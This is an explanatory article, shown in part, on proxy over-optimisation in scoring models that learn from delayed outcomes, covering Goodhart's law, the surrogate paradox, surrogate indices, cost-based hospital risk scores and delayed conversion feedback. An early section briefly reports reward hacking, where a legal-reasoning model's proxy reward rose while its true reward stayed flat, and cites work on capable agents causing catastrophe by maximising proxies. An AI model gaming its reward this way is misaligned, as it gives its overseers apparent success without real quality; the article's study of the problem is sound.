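# Proxy over-optimisation in scoring models trained on delayed outcomes

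## What these scoring models are and how they can fail

A scoring model, or scorer, is a learned model that gives each option a number, so that a person or program can choose by comparing the numbers. Hospitals can use scorers to decide which patients get extra care, lenders to decide who gets credit, and companies that run several language models to decide which one answers a query. In many of these settings, the result people care about arrives weeks or months after the choice. Developers therefore train the scorer on a measure that is available sooner, and decisions based on that measure can stop improving the delayed result. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law.

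### The parts of a scoring system

A company help desk might receive 1,000 requests a day and send each one to Team A or Team B. Each request is a case, and the two teams are the options. When a case comes in, the scorer uses what the desk knows at that moment (the wording of the request, the type of machine, the hour) to compute a score for each team. In the simplest arrangement, the request automatically goes to the team with the higher score. A scorer that distributes cases among several handlers in this way is called a router.

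The desk wants repairs that last. Its outcome is "still fixed after 60 days", which nobody can observe sooner. Maturation is the wait until an outcome can count as final, and a case has matured once its 60 days are over. The early signal is whether the team closed the request the same day, which the desk knows by the evening. The desk trains its scorer on past requests and their same-day closures, so a high score for Team A means, in effect, that Team A will probably close this request today. Every so often the desk retrains the scorer by adding recent requests to the training records and fitting it again. These newer records come from decisions that an earlier version of the scorer guided, and they show how the chosen team did but not how the other team would have done.

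A proxy is anything the desk optimises in place of the outcome. Examples are same-day closure, a training label the desk builds from it, such as "closed the same day and quiet for a week", and the score itself. Optimisation pressure is how strongly decisions or training favour high values of the proxy. A desk applies little pressure if it consults the score only to break ties, and much more if it always follows the higher score.

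### Why delay forces a substitute

If the desk handles 1,000 requests a day and each outcome takes 60 days to arrive, it makes 60,000 decisions before it learns the first outcome. If it retrains weekly, it will have retrained eight times by then. After that, about 60,000 requests are always awaiting outcomes, and the newest outcomes come from decisions made 60 days earlier, when the desk may have had different staff and software.

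People also use proxies when the thing they care about is complex and hard to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. The help desk, by contrast, can measure its outcome well enough, but too late to help with today's requests. It could decide by coin toss for two months and train on the results, but few managers would accept 60,000 decisions made that way.

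### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s many central banks began steering the quantity of money to control inflation, which they could not set directly. Of the several ways to measure money, each country tended to pick the one that had so far shown the most stable relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 explain part of that, but Charles Goodhart recalled, in an account reposted under the title *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

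At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper on the British experience as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Marilyn Strathern used the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

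Goodhart meant the remark as a joke, and by his own account he based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It is an adage and has exceptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls it a useful warning rather than a theorem about every scorer.

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the warning concerns real regularities, not coincidences, and that these regularities depend on the arrangements in force when the data were collected. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve very little, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The help desk's old records may likewise show a real link between quick closure and lasting repair, but that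 link formed while nobody was assigning requests by expected speed.

Proxy over-optimisation is optimising a proxy past the point where further gains in the proxy stop improving the outcome or make it worse. Papers differ on whether the term covers a plateau as well as a decline. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) includes both, describing further optimisation as "ineffective or harmful". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reserves the term for cases where the true objective eventually gets worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a sequence in which the proxy keeps improving while quality first stalls and then falls.

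In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward (the score it was trained to raise) climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 scored answers, while its true reward stayed flat. The run would have looked successful to anyone who watched only the proxy. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

### Prediction error, overfitting and input drift

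Other faults can produce a disappointing scorer, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest failure is ordinary prediction error, such as when the scorer rates a printer fault as a quick job for Team A and the job takes three days. A scorer that ran in the background without influencing any decision would make the same mistake. Over-optimisation, by contrast, arises only when someone acts on the score or trains against it.

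Overfitting is a failure to generalise from the training sample. Suppose Team B happened to close every request containing the word "monitor" in one fortnight, and the scorer now rates Team B higher whenever the word appears. The desk can catch this by testing the scorer on requests kept out of training. The same test cannot detect a bad early signal, because the test requests carry the same substitute label as the training requests. A scorer could predict same-day closure without error on thousands of new requests and still send them to the team whose repairs fail in week three.

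Overfitting and proxy over-optimisation are still related. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting can be treated as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is performance on a finite sample and the goal is performance in general. They also found that more training data reduced over-optimisation, but the labels in their experiments came from the same model that stood in for the truth. The help desk's labels record only whether a ticket was closed, so adding more of them gives no further information about whether the fix lasted.

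Input drift is a change in the cases that reach the scorer. If the company replaces its laptops, the desk will get fewer dead batteries and more docking-station faults, and a scorer trained on few docking-station faults will do worse. For each kind of fault, though, quick closure may still predict lasting repair as well as it did before. Proxy drift is a weakening or reversal of this relation between quick closure and lasting repair. It can happen without any change in the incoming requests, for example if technicians start closing tickets with temporary patches. A monitor that compares new requests with old ones will then show nothing unusual.

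Over-optimisation can cause proxy drift, and so can outside events such as the 1973–74 oil shock. Drift and over-optimisation are harder to tell apart when optimisation itself changes the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how this happens in language models. Developers collect human judgements on one range of answers, but training against those judgements moves the model to a different range, on which the scorer has had little data. The effect resembles input drift, but the optimisation itself causes it. Changing the routing policy would not bring back the old laptops, but relaxing the optimisation would move the language model's answers back towards the range the scorer learned from.

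### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, extending an earlier list by Garrabrant.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for high values of an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Team B's excellent record on network faults comes partly from skill and partly from a run of easy faults in the month the records cover. When the desk sends Team B all its network faults, fewer repairs last than the record suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

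Whether this counts as Goodhart's law is disputed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the measure was imperfect before anyone optimised it and is no worse afterwards, so nothing has collapsed. The objection has force because, if well-behaved noise is the only fault, a higher score still predicts a better outcome on average, and the desk gets less than it expected but is not harmed. Gao and colleagues reason similarly about their own results. The true score fell while the proxy rose, which well-behaved noise could not have caused, so they infer that the noise was worse-behaved or that another variant of Goodhart's law was at work.

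The *extremal* variant appears when selection reaches a range where the old relation no longer holds. Suppose the help desk's records accurately show that shorter jobs were more likely to close the same day and to stay fixed, but nearly all the recorded jobs took between one and six hours. The scorer extends the pattern and gives its highest scores to assignments that a team can finish in two minutes. These jobs are usually restarts, after which the fault comes back.

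*Causal* failure can occur when the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. Simple requests close quickly and stay fixed, so same-day closure and lasting repair are correlated in the records. Sending a difficult request to the faster team does not make it simple, so same-day closures increase without an increase in lasting repairs. Lasting repairs may even decrease. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which an early signal is associated with good outcomes in individual cases, yet acting to raise it makes outcomes worse.

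One proxy can fail in more than one of these ways. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal failure. Longer answers may be better only up to a point (extremal), or they may look better because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer doesn't improve it (causal).

The *adversarial* variant needs another party with its own aims. Team B learns that same-day closures bring it budget, so it starts closing every open request at five o'clock, with a note asking the employee to submit a new one in the morning. Goodhart returned to this kind of failure decades later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models scorers such as those that allocate consumer credit. The historical training data are clean, but people scored later can alter their inputs at some cost to themselves. A scorer that ignores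 this rates them too favourably. Hennessy and Goodhart propose working out in advance how people will respond to a given set of weights and correcting the predictions accordingly. This assumes that the designer knows what manipulation costs, and even where the correction works, people still spend effort on manipulation that no longer benefits them.

The same forum post fairly criticises the adversarial category as too broad, and notes that it is defined by agents and their motives while the regressional and extremal categories are statistical. The four categories are also not cleanly separate in practice, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that they often occur together.

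### When a proxy is worth using

Proxies are still useful because, as Neth grants, they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. He asks under what conditions maximising one leads to bad results. His example is a university department that maximises its publication count. At first the research improves as the count rises, so Neth calls the proxy "locally valid" near the starting point. Later the department's members publish many variations of one paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Neth shows that full maximisation must eventually leave things worse than at the start if resources are limited and the proxy leaves out something so important that reducing that thing to its minimum would be worse than the status quo. The result doesn't establish when the harm begins, and a help desk that can only choose between two teams may never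 push its proxy that far.

In other theoretical work, too, the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how strongly it is optimised. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe by maximising any proxy with a realistic amount of detail. Under a mild condition, however, maximising some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

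A weaker correlation between proxy and goal does not always mean that optimising the proxy harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes cases in which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises from cases in which it stops short of its best value. It also describes a benign case, in which the correlation fades among the highest proxy values but the goal keeps improving. A help desk that found almost no correlation between proxy and goal among its top-scored requests therefore could not conclude from that alone that the scorer was doing harm.

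A good correlation between proxy and target in old records is also inconclusive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that it does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target, and recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. For the help desk, that means assigning some requests by expected speed and waiting 60 days to see which repairs have held.

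## Choosing an early signal to stand in for the outcome

The help desk can see in its own numbers how the surrogate paradox arises. Suppose it spends a trial period assigning requests at random, so that each team gets 500 a day and the same mix of easy and difficult faults. Once the cases have matured, the records for a typical day look like this:

| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
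| Requests | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Closed the same day | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) | 700 (70%) |
| Closed the same day and still fixed after 60 days | 240 (60% of those closed) | 240 (80%) | 480 (69%) |
| Closed later and still fixed after 60 days | 35 (35% of the rest) | 110 (55%) | 145 (48%) |
| All requests still fixed after 60 days | 275 (55%) | 350 (70%) | 625 (62.5%) |

Requests that closed the same day were much more likely to stay fixed, 69% against 48%, and the pattern holds within each team. That comparison isn't enough to justify using same-day closure as the early signal. A scorer trained on it will usually rate Team A higher, because Team A closes more requests the same day. If the desk sends everything to Team A and the team keeps up its rates, same-day closures rise from 700 to 800 a day, but lasting repairs fall from 625 to 550. Sending everything to Team B would have produced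 only 600 same-day closures but 700 lasting repairs.

The paradox arises because the gap between 69% and 48% is a difference between quick and slow requests, whereas the scorer has to compare teams. Whether or not a request closes the same day, Team A's repair is 20 percentage points less likely to last than Team B's, perhaps because Team A restarts machines where Team B replaces parts.

### Prentice's criterion

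Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because a cancer trial that measures survival can take years, while tumour size is available much sooner. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that an early measure must meet before it can replace the outcome in a trial. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the option, Y the outcome, S the early signal and X whatever was known about the case beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". For the help desk, the criterion requires that knowing which team handled a request must not help predict whether the repair will last, once you know the kind of request and whether it closed the same day. Same-day closure fails because a request closed that day has an 80% chance of staying fixed if Team B handled it and a 60% chance if Team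 A did.

An option can violate the criterion by affecting the outcome through a route that bypasses the signal. For example, smaller school classes may raise pupils' later earnings by improving non-cognitive skills that test scores do not fully capture.

The criterion can also fail because some unrecorded factor affects both the signal and the outcome. This can happen even when the desk assigns requests at random. For example, difficult faults may take longer to close and come back more often, while the desk keeps no record of difficulty. A fast team will close some difficult faults the same day, whereas a slower team would leave them overnight. Difficult faults then make up a larger share of the fast team's same-day closures, so a smaller share of those repairs last, even if the two teams' workmanship is identical.

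### The surrogate index

A single signal rarely carries the whole effect of an option, so Athey and colleagues combine several into what they call a surrogate index. This is the expected outcome given all the early signals and the case's prior characteristics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The method combines older records of signals and outcomes with a newer experiment that has recorded options and signals but no outcomes yet. The older records need not show which option each case received. The researcher uses them to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the signals, applies the model to every case in the experiment, and compares the average prediction for each option. In the simplest linear version, this means multiplying an option's effect on each signal by that signal's weight in the model, then adding the results.

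An index built from a poor signal can rank teams in the wrong order. If the help desk built one from same-day closure alone, a request closed that day would count as 0.69 of a lasting repair and any other request as 0.48. Team A would average 64.5% and Team B 60.5%, so the index would put Team A 4 points ahead when Team B is really 15 points ahead.

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of error. The error equals the difference between options among cases with the same signal, here 20 points, multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the signal comes closer to revealing which option the case received. Same-day closure is a weak indicator of which team did the work, so the factor is about 0.95 and the error is 19 points. A better-chosen second signal could reduce the error. If Team A's restarts mostly fail within days, a record of whether the employee contacted the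 desk again that week would separate many of them from real repairs.

The index gives the correct average effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the option a case received in the experiment is unrelated to how the case would have turned out under either option. Random assignment guarantees this. A dispatcher who quietly sends the awkward jobs to Team B breaks it.
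- **Surrogacy.** The signals, taken together, satisfy Prentice's criterion. An important signal that nobody recorded is enough to break this.
- **Comparability.** The same signals predict the same outcome in the older records as in the experiment. This breaks when the new options produce the signal in a different way.

Comparability can fail in online advertising. When advertisements are informative, people who click are often interested in the item, so clicks predict purchases. An index built on clicks from these advertisements will overrate clickbait, which attracts clicks from people who aren't interested. Athey and colleagues suggest also including in the index the time people spend on the seller's website. This should reduce the error because uninterested visitors have little reason to stay.

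No statistical test can show whether the three assumptions hold when outcomes are in one data set and options are in the other. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the index on a case where they already knew the answer. They used a randomised trial from the late 1980s of GAIN, a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over the following nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, they built an index from three other sites and applied it to the first six quarters of Riverside data on employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

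The effect estimated from the index was 6.1 points. Assuming that the early gain in employment would last gave a higher estimate of 11.7 points, because it ignored the fact that the programme's effect faded. An index based on only one quarter of early data gave 1.1 points.

Athey and colleagues also used the full nine years of data to test the assumptions directly. With six quarters of signals, they found no evidence against surrogacy, but comparability failed. People with the same early records had employment rates about one percentage point lower in Riverside than at the other sites. This difference was small enough that the estimate was still nearly right, but a researcher with only the early data could not have known that. If comparability is not assumed, the same data are consistent with any effect between −7.6 and +19.4 points. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a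 public library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies, so that later users have a track record to rely on.

Unlike a training course, which ends, a routing rule usually stays in force. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* shows that the standard index is biased if the option keeps affecting people after the short test. Users may respond strongly to a feature because it is new and then lose interest, or they may need time to learn how to use it. The paper extends the index by predicting later signals from earlier ones, and then predicting the outcome from those. In two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, the extension reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasting methods.

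### Comparing averages for each option

A simpler test checks directly for the surrogate paradox. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) describe this test in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, as part of a set of checks for scorers that learn from quick signals. They work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, and their case study is a system that chooses which of about five push notifications to send each user. The outcome is a conversion, such as a purchase or booking, within 30 days, but the system had been learning from a signal available the same day.

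The option-level check uses cases whose options were chosen at random and whose outcomes are now known. The developer calculates the average signal and average outcome for each option, ranks the options on both, and correlates the two rankings. The correlation ranges from +1 (identical order) to −1 (reverse order). Lee and colleagues advise stopping if it is clearly negative. A positive result justifies only a live test, because the signal can still fail in other ways.

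Lee and colleagues first tried the check on simulated data with five options, whose true success rates ranged from 10% to 30%. They constructed a signal that followed the outcome in individual cases but gave the worst option the largest artificial boost. Its correlation with the outcome was +0.77 across individual cases but −1.0 across options. A scorer that maximised the signal chose the worst option, with results 50% below random choice. They also built a harmless version, in which the boost favoured the best option. Its case-level correlation was +0.80, so it would have been hard to tell the harmful signal from the harmless one by their case-level correlations alone.

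A second experiment used public data on forest cover and produced the paradox without an artificial boost. The options were seven types of cover, a choice succeeded if it matched the type present, and the signal was a classifier's confidence. Lee and colleagues gave rare types progressively more weight in training, a common remedy when some types have few examples. The classifier chose rare types more often as a result, though they are seldom correct. Choosing by confidence did 50% better than always choosing the best single type when there was no reweighting, but 83% worse at the strongest setting.

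The option-level correlation fell from +1.0 to −0.82 over the same range. At the middle setting it was still +0.21, but the scorer was already 27% worse than the best single type. A developer who rejected signals only when this correlation was negative would have accepted this one. The case-level correlation was +0.32 at that setting and still slightly positive at the next, where the option-level correlation had turned negative. The option-level check therefore gave an earlier warning than the case-level one, but only after the damage had begun. A rank correlation describes the order of all the options, while the damage depends on which ones the scorer picks.

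On the live notification system, the same-day signal correlated positively with conversion across individual users, but its correlation across the five options was about −0.8. The option-level correlation became positive when Lee and colleagues widened the window over which they measured the signal. The live result is suggestive but weak. Of the 120 possible orderings of five options, 8 give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so chance alone would produce a result this bad about 7% of the time. The averages used to rank the options are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues call the deployment an anecdote and base their argument on the experiments with known answers.

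Lee and colleagues later deployed a scorer trained on a signal that had passed their checks, using five messages and assigning them at random in a 10% slice. In the new data, the one-day signal would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. But the overall business result was null. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages, which performed almost identically in the group of users that produced most conversions, so no choice of signal could have led to a much better message. In the one group where the messages did differ, the scorer beat random assignment by 43%, but this was an exploratory subgroup finding.

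The live evidence so far supports using the check to reject bad signals, but it does not yet show that a signal that passes leads to more conversions. To settle that, they would need to randomly assign users to a scorer trained on the old signal or one trained on the new signal, then wait for the conversions. They have not yet run this comparison.

A rank correlation between two options can only be +1 or −1, so a help desk with two teams should look at the size of the differences instead. Team A is 20 points ahead on same-day closure and 15 points behind on lasting repair. With 500 requests per team per day, a few weeks of matured records would show that this reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance. The desk should also compare the teams separately for each common kind of fault, since a scorer may choose a team for each request, and the reversal may occur for printer problems but not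 for password problems.

### Why early signals worked at Netflix

Netflix has far more evidence than Thumbtack, and most of it is encouraging. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-analysed 200 of the company's experiments on personalisation algorithms. These contained 1,098 test arms, each a group of users who received a particular version and were compared with a control group. The researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days. In about 95% of cases, the prediction led to the same statistical conclusion as the full measurement.

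That figure needs context. About 79% of the versions showed no statistically significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that always answered "no difference" would have agreed 79% of the time. The results for successful versions are more informative. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% showed a significant gain at 63 days and none were significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant gain at 63 days.

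This may be worthwhile for Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed successes, while shorter tests could let it run up to four times as many.

The Netflix and Thumbtack results are compatible because the two companies used their signals differently. Netflix predicted a 63-day average from the first 14 days of the same measure, so its signal was already part of the outcome, making up 22% of the average. Thumbtack's system treated a user's reaction on the day of a message as a stand-in for a purchase or booking weeks later, but a message can easily provoke a reaction without making anyone more likely to buy.

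Comparability was also easier to satisfy at Netflix. Zhang and colleagues trained their predictions either on the same users before the experiment or on another experiment in the same product area. They also analysed past experiments that had run for 63 days, so nobody had designed the versions being tested to score well on the 14-day prediction.

That last condition may stop holding once a company starts to rely on a signal. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Mårten Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, gives the example of likes on songs. When users like songs of their own accord, it suggests that they will stay, so likes are a useful early signal. But a team can raise likes by making the button larger or adding an animation. Schultzberg recalls teams that raised a proxy by 20% in this way and later found that the long-term measure had barely moved. He gives no data from these experiments,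 so his account illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

Combining signals does not fully solve this. Schultzberg warns that if a prediction of a customer's lifetime value gives heavy weight to likes, a team can raise the prediction just by raising likes. A surrogate index has the same problem when it is used as a scorer's training target. Athey and colleagues designed it to estimate the effect of a given option, but a scorer is used to find the options that rate highest on it, and some of these may raise the signals in ways not found in the older records. Schultzberg advises using several signals that differ from one another and being suspicious when only one of them improves.

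### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

A proxy can also relate to the outcome differently in different groups of people. The best-known example comes from American hospitals, which use risk scores to select patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. The main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

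The score was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but the developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. This seemed reasonable because sicker patients generally cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programme was partly intended to save money. The model did not use race as an input.

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8). This was because about $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work, to the way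 doctors treat Black patients, and to the trust those patients have in doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

They estimated the effect on admissions to the programme by replacing, in a simulation, healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the imbalance. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from the same score bands.

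Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
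| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Its predictions of cost were moderately worse, but that matters only to the extent that predicting cost was the real aim.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer then changed only the model's label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

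Unlike the help desk, the hospital did not have to wait for a better label, because its records already contained diagnoses and laboratory results. But measuring illness does not settle what the programme should optimise. The study did not test hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. A patient with six chronic conditions may gain less from another nurse's visit than a patient with three, and finding out would require an experiment that offered the programme at random.

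Within days, the study prompted New York regulators to call on UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to stop using it or show that there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company defended the algorithm.

Later researchers have looked for ways to detect a bad label before deployment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure of how differently a model learns from two groups' data. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients was 0.47 when the label was total cost and indistinguishable from zero when it was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, racial differences remained significant even with the chronic-conditions label.

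If no better label is available, a developer can sometimes improve predictions of the true outcome by giving the model fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that an extra input can improve the prediction of a proxy while worsening the prediction of the true outcome. In the simplest case, this happens when the extra input, given the model's other inputs, is related to the proxy but is either unrelated to the true outcome or related to it in the opposite direction.

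Suppose a help-desk scorer is trained to predict same-day closure, and Team B goes home at four. If the time of each request is an input, the scorer will learn to rate Team B lower for late-afternoon requests, because the team finishes those repairs the next morning, even if they last just as well. Leaving out the time would make the scorer worse at predicting same-day closure but better at predicting lasting repair.

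Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients. It is hard to know which inputs to leave out, because a developer can measure how an input relates to the proxy but usually has to assume how it relates to the outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of cases, which may be too few to train a model but enough to compare sets of inputs.

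## Building training labels from late, noisy and missing outcomes

A label is the value a scorer learns to predict for each past case. A help desk that wants a better label than same-day closure can try to build one from the outcome itself. But the outcomes of recent cases are still pending, those that have arrived vary by chance, and nobody sees what the other team would have done with the same case.

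### When a pending case looks like a failure

Online advertisers want to predict which clicks will lead to a conversion, such as a purchase, and conversions can happen up to a month after the click. If an advertiser trains a scorer on recent clicks, a customer who will buy next week looks the same as one who will never buy. Counting both as failures lowers every estimate, especially for options whose outcomes are slow.

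Suppose Offer 1 eventually converts 15% of clicks with an average delay of 5 days, and Offer 2 converts 20% with an average delay of 10 days. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of conversions that have arrived t days after the click is 1 − e^(−t/m). Multiplying this by the eventual rate gives the rate the advertiser sees:

| Days since the click | Offer 1 | Offer 2 |
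|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| 14 | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30 | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Eventually | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Offer 1 looks better until day 11, when the two rates cross. Using two weeks of data doesn't solve the problem, because most of those clicks are less than 11 days old. With steady traffic, the clicks from the last 14 days would show 10.0% for Offer 1 and 9.2% for Offer 2.

The help desk has the opposite problem, because the event it waits for is a breakdown. A repair that has held for ten days looks like a success, so a team whose repairs fail slowly will look better than it is.

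### Chapelle's delayed-feedback model

Chapelle proposed an influential remedy in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), which models the delay alongside the conversion. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, restate its likelihood, the function that measures how well a set of parameters explains the records. Each click contributes one of two terms to the log-likelihood:

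- converted after d days: log p + log λ − λd
- not converted by age a: log[(1 − p) + p·e^(−λa)]

Here p is the probability that the click ever converts, and λ is the daily rate at which eventual buyers convert, so their average delay is 1/λ days. Both p and λ depend on the click's characteristics, such as its campaign.

For a converted click, log p is the log-probability that the customer buys, and log λ − λd is the log-density of a delay of d days. For an unconverted click, the second term adds the probability that the customer will never buy, 1 − p, to the probability that the customer will buy but take longer than a days, p·e^(−λa).

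For Offer 2 on day 7, these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.099. About 11% of the clicks still pending then will eventually convert, compared with just over 1% of those still pending on day 30. The longer a click stays pending, the closer the model therefore comes to counting it as a failure. After fitting both parts, the advertiser uses p to choose between offers and no longer needs the delay model.

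This likelihood is slow to maximise because it is non-convex, so an optimiser can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. Safari and colleagues suggest a faster method, which is to fit an ordinary logistic regression that wrongly counts pending clicks as failures, estimate the delays separately, and then correct the regression. In the example, about half of Offer 2's conversions have arrived by day 7, and dividing 10.1% by that share recovers 20%.

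The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the delays. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, change over time, have long tails and often fit no standard distribution. Chapelle's model also assumes that the true conversion probability stays fixed and that a conversion is never undone, so a shop that accepts returns would have to define its outcome carefully.

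### Waiting, reweighting and correcting labels

The simplest alternative is to wait a fixed time before labelling any case. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) tests how a short wait affects model performance, using about 16 million clicks released by the advertising company Criteo, with delays of up to 30 days. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen converting click above a randomly chosen non-converting one. A model trained on labels from a short window scored about 2 percentage points lower than one trained on final labels, and the gap closed as the window approached 30 days. Longer waits could only help in this test because the data set was fixed, but in a live system they also mean training on older, possibly outdated cases.

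A developer can also train on early labels but weight them differently. Out of 1,000 seven-day-old clicks on Offer 2, about 101 have converted, although 200 eventually will. Counting each conversion 1.99 times and each other click 0.89 times restores the final proportions of 200 to 800. Reweighting closed part of the gap on the Criteo data, but it requires estimating the weights from cases whose labels have had time to change. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) applies one such method only to Criteo data, because its private data sets had delays of less than a day. Such short delays would have left too few cases for estimating the weights, and few wrong labels to correct.

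Systems that train continuously can instead record every click as a failure at once, then add a second, successful record if a conversion arrives. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes this as one of the two standard approaches, along with waiting. It keeps the scorer up to date, but the false failures stay in the data. Once every conversion has arrived, 1,000 clicks on Offer 2 have produced 1,200 records with 200 successes, a rate of 16.7% instead of 20%. The rate for Offer 1 is 13.0%. Both rates are too low, but the offers are in the right order. Before the slow conversions arrive, the order can be wrong.

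In *TWICE*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) combine fresh labels with a separate delay model at the video company Kuaishou. They point out that early labels alone cannot distinguish an option that rarely converts from one that converts slowly, so information about delays has to come from conversions that arrive later. But if a sales promotion doubles the number of clicks this week, a larger share of today's purchases will come from recent clicks, and the average delay in those conversions will appear to fall even though no customer is buying faster.

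To correct for this, Li and colleagues weight each past group of clicks by its expected number of conversions. Late conversions then update only the delay model, while fresh clicks update the conversion model. In a live test, the system increased conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The method assumes that clicks within broad groups have similar delays and that the scorer's past predictions were right on average. It also needs a second model and a store of old predictions. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) cites this kind of extra infrastructure as a reason to avoid separate delay models.

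### Updating a prediction as the outcome unfolds

Some outcomes build up day by day, so a developer can learn from a case well before its outcome is complete. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses these partial outcomes to recommend podcasts at Spotify, where the outcome is the number of days someone listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Waiting for complete outcomes would leave the system with no evidence about any show released in the past two months.

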